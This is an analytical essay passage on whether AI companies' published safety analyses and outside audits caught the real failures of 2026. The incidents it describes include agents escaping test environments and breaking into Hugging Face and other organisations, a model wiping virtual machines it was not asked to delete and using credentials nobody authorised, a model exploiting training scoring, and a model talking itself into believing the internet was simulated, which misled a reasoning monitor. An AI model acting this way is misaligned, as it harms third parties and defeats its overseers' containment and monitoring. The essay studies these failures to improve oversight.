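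Combining these proposals would copy the whole reform. A public body would keep a list of accredited auditors, exclude those with other business at the company, and draw one at random. A levy would fund her fixed fee. A second team would repeat a sample of her tests, and her record of accuracy would affect her future fees. With only a handful of qualified auditors, the draw might not be very random, and each auditor would sometimes have to learn an unfamiliar company's systems. Nobody has tried this with AI, though a regulator could begin with the repeat checks, which would let a company keep its chosen auditor.

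Even an honest auditor needs someone to act on her findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside assessment also requires measurement standards, ways to report failures to the people affected, and a duty to fix what the auditor finds. Without clearly assigned responsibilities, she warned, outside assessment could become "a checkbox exercise". Gujarat's factories had a regulator that could punish them once it had accurate readings. But under the White House accord, a company that receives a damning audit in 2027 would be free to launch the model anyway.

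---

*This note is for the editor and is not part of the section.* I did not use page S3, the Gujarat paper. According to the researcher's note, the paper was refused as "not to be used", with an instruction not to look for it at another address, and S3 appears to be such an address. I based the Gujarat passages on your brief and general knowledge of the published study, so they have no source marker and need checking. If you clear S3, I can add the detailed figures.

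## Did the analyses catch the problems that later came to light?

Even an honest, independent auditor can approve an analysis that misjudges the danger. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed several serious faults in the summer of 2026, so readers can now compare what each company had published with what was happening at the time.

A safety analysis can fail because its author overlooked a hazard, misjudged one, or described a safeguard that wasn't working. In the invented example, the team might never ask whether the model could break out of its test environment. It might consider biological weapons but set the threshold too high at 60, or it might rely on filters that somebody had switched off.

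### The contractor chats

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons "very low" while the company's biological filters were off on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and contractors generated about 133 million exchanges in that time, according to The Next Web. Outside vendors vetted these contractors, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even an attacker with basic technical training.

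Anthropic admitted in August that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The report had missed a hazard, much as the Nimrod's safety case missed the lack of fire suppression. The filters on those platforms had also failed, because a setting meant only for internal use had switched them off.

The gap probably did no harm. Anthropic had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people were supposed to provoke the model. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This search depended on Sonnet 5 recognising the dangerous transcripts. Even if staff had also read 1,000 random unflagged exchanges and found nothing harmful, they could only have concluded, with 95%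 confidence, that fewer than about 400,000 of the 133 million exchanges were harmful.

Anthropic also concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about. It had already found one on the same platforms in April, when an outside tip led it to discover that a few contractors had used models they weren't supposed to have access to. One of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, was exposed for about two weeks without its biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

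### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out on July 9, days before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. These dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advise that the evaluation need not stop |
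| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI takes a compromised internal system offline |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| July 9 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-5.6 card |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI investigates a new alert and connects its agents with the break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The people who wrote the card may not have known either.

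In the card, OpenAI rated its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, High for cybersecurity but below Critical, partly because it could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. The break-in does not clearly contradict that rating, because an internal research model that the card did not cover did most of the damage. Sol agents took part, but they reproduced a method another agent had found, used credentials others had shared, and copied a small amount of private data.

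OpenAI came closer to predicting the incident in the card's section on Sol's behaviour as a coding agent. It reported that Sol was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what users intended. In one case, Sol couldn't find the virtual machines a user had asked it to delete, so it wiped three others. In another, it used credentials the user had not authorised. OpenAI suspected that this happened partly because Sol was more persistent when it reasoned for a long time, and stressed that such behaviour remained rare.

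Persistence turned out to be one of the main causes of the break-in. The agents had been working on an evaluation of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. OpenAI had therefore identified a relevant hazard and part of its cause, but did not explain in its card what would keep such a model inside a hacking test.

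The card's short section on security is about thieves who might steal the model or customer data. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning. It used them on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it had learned from the incident.

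On August 3, OpenAI updated the card with results on another kind of attack but left the introduction's claims about cybersecurity unchanged. Someone who read only the introduction would still not learn that Sol had taken part in the break-in.

### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. An outside partner had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding left them with internet access. The models got into the real systems of three organisations, and one model published harmful code that ran on 15 real computers.

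Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which unintended internet access might have been possible. Mowshowitz mistakenly wrote that models had had such access 141,006 times. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic relies partly on monitoring to notice misbehaviour, and Mowshowitz asked a good question about this: "So, are you sure you would notice?" Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had detected the intrusion.

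In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore already had evidence in its files of how that model behaved on real systems when it published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in February, and when METR reviewed the report. METR had complained that Anthropic's tests of the model's goals relied too much on artificial scenarios, but neither organization knew about the real incident. The early version may have behaved differently from the released model, so the incident would not necessarily have changed the report's conclusion.

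Anthropic had considered the underlying hazard in earlier system cards, which described models that acted recklessly or talked themselves into ignoring inconvenient evidence. For example, Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic (2026) conceded that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The auditing had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved by permitted means.

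Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic reviewed. If such runs were spread evenly, a team that tested a model 1,000 times would have a 4% chance of seeing one. Calling a behaviour rare is less reassuring when a company runs hundreds of thousands of tests, because the behaviour can still occur several times.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), containment failed because the company had mostly relied on a single safeguard, the configuration of the test environment. In April it had begun a large effort to strengthen its security and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. In that effort, the company overlooked evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments.

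### What could a reader have noticed?

| Failure | Example | Could an outside reader have noticed? |
|---|---|---|
| The author never considered the hazard | Contractor platforms, in Anthropic's February report | Only by knowing about the platforms and asking why they were missing |
| The author considered the hazard but judged it wrongly | Overly persistent models, in OpenAI's card | Partly, because the card described the behaviour |
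| A safeguard did not work | Anthropic's biological filters and its closed test environments | Almost certainly not, without logs or a test |

Readers are most likely to catch a problem when the author reports the evidence but misjudges it. In OpenAI's card, the examples of Sol ignoring limits appear more than 30 pages away from the evaluation that led to the break-in. A careful reader could have connected them and asked about containment. That reader would not have known that models had already escaped, but the question might have reached someone who did.

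Anthropic's first account of its own incidents contained a similar clue. On July 30 the company wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. But it also reported that one model, Claude Mythos 5, had reasoned that publishing the harmful code would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet was fake. A sceptical reader could have doubted that this belief was sincere.

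Anthropic later tested this by replaying parts of the incident with stronger signs that the targets were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it mostly continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes its reasoning as biased and says it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs. It attributes the mistake to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. The first account was hasty, but outsiders could question it only because Anthropic had published it, including the awkward details.

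A missing hazard is harder to notice than a weak argument. Mowshowitz observed that the August Risk Report mostly covers models that cause harm on purpose. None of its eight pathways to catastrophe includes a model that attacks an unrelated company while trying to pass a test. He made this criticism only after he had learned from the Hugging Face break-in what to look for. Anthropic can reasonably reply that none of these incidents was a catastrophe, but a more capable model could do much more damage in the same way.

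Authors could make gaps easier to see by listing every way people or other software can reach a model, with the safeguards on each. For Anthropic, the list would include customers, employees, contractors and outside testers. If contractors were left out, a reader might not notice, but an employee who worked with them probably would.

A reader cannot tell from a written analysis that a filter is switched off, however carefully she reads. Casar was therefore right to ask Anthropic for logs, and to ask whether anyone had been responsible for reviewing network traffic from the test environments. An author can help by reporting when she last tested a safeguard. "Filters block these requests" gives a reader nothing to check. The reader would learn much more from "On June 1, we sent 50 forbidden requests through each of four routes, and the filters blocked all of them on three," and she would know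 to ask about the fourth route.

### When review found the fault

Anthropic discovered its fourth incident, from January, because it was assembling transcripts to share with METR. It noticed that its July search had missed a set of runs with internet access, including the one that contained the incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, far more than before, and found no other cases as serious as the four. Anthropic found the gap while preparing evidence for an outsider, before METR had read anything, which is consistent with the sharpening hypothesis.

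Anthropic had begun to use monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. When it ran them on transcripts of the earlier incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's arguments led the monitor to conclude, as the model had, that everything was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this behaviour.

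Outside testing also improved OpenAI's safeguards before it released GPT-5.6. Four private organisations spent more than a month looking for universal jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards on many different forbidden requests. OpenAI wrote that it dealt with all their findings before launch. The UK AI Security Institute found such jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the specific ones the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to reveal more.

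OpenAI asked these testers to test its safeguards against customers who might misuse the model, and their work improved those safeguards. The models that broke into Hugging Face were running without the full safeguards, so better protection against jailbreaks would not have stopped them. If a company asks testers narrow questions, it can miss a larger danger even when their answers are excellent.

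Publishing a failure can also help other companies find their own. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and some of the incidents it found were months old. Casar complained that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them. If he is right, that is a good argument for requiring companies to disclose such incidents.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

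The broadest evidence comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on November 18, 2026. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

Most of these findings did not call for a response. The researchers kept 211 that were unfavourable, were based on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each one, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only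 if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly credited the outside finding.

They found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86%. They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86% may greatly overstate how often companies did nothing. A company might fix a problem privately because announcing the fix would tell attackers where to look. It might include the fix in its next model without mentioning the outsider, or have found the same problem itself. The study would have produced the same result whether companies had fixed all 179 problems but publicly credited the outsider for only one in seven, or had fixed just 25 and credited the outsider every time.

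A researcher counting responses to findings could miss some of the fixes to GPT-5.6. OpenAI did not name the four private organisations in its card or describe each problem and its repair, so the researcher could hardly match a fix to a finding. If one of the four later published its findings, OpenAI might appear to have ignored a problem it had fixed.

The study could also understate the problem. A company that announces a new filter has documented a response, but the filter may not work or may not run on all of the company's traffic. The researchers could count only published findings, and some evaluators need the company's permission to publish.

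Casper and his colleagues claim only that there is limited public evidence that companies respond consistently, in a way that others can attribute and verify. That is a serious criticism even if most companies are quietly fixing problems, because outsiders can't tell which companies are fixing them and which are ignoring them. Companies could show this with little effort by numbering each outside finding and reporting whether they had fixed it, rejected it or were still working on it. They could withhold the details until the fix was in place.

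### Missing from the record

Checking safety analyses against known failures makes the analyses look bad, because every comparison begins with something that went wrong. To learn how often the analyses are right, researchers would also need cases where a company identified a hazard, acted on it and prevented the harm. Few people hear about those cases, and it is hard to prove that the harm would have happened otherwise.

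In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training for Mythos Preview after the model began to exploit flaws in how the company scored its work. In April, it stopped changing its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. Anthropic suspects that this work may have prevented worse incidents. But it did not do the work mainly for an auditor, so even proof that the work prevented them would not show that outside readers had helped.

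Hidden failures distort the record in the opposite direction. The contractor platforms kept no logs of the affected traffic for reviewers to examine, and the victims had not noticed the test incidents. METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody knows what share of all such incidents these are. METR wants companies to track them systematically, and independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

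Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again, which gives some idea of how many similar incidents it might have missed. If the search could detect only half of such cases, it would have had about a 6% chance of finding all four. This is encouraging, but Anthropic designed the search after learning what those incidents looked like. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, so it would probably miss a different kind of failure, such as a filter that someone had switched off.

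A company that searches hard will also report more incidents than one that doesn't, and may look less safe as a result. Readers can allow for this only if companies say how many runs they searched and what they were looking for, as Anthropic did.
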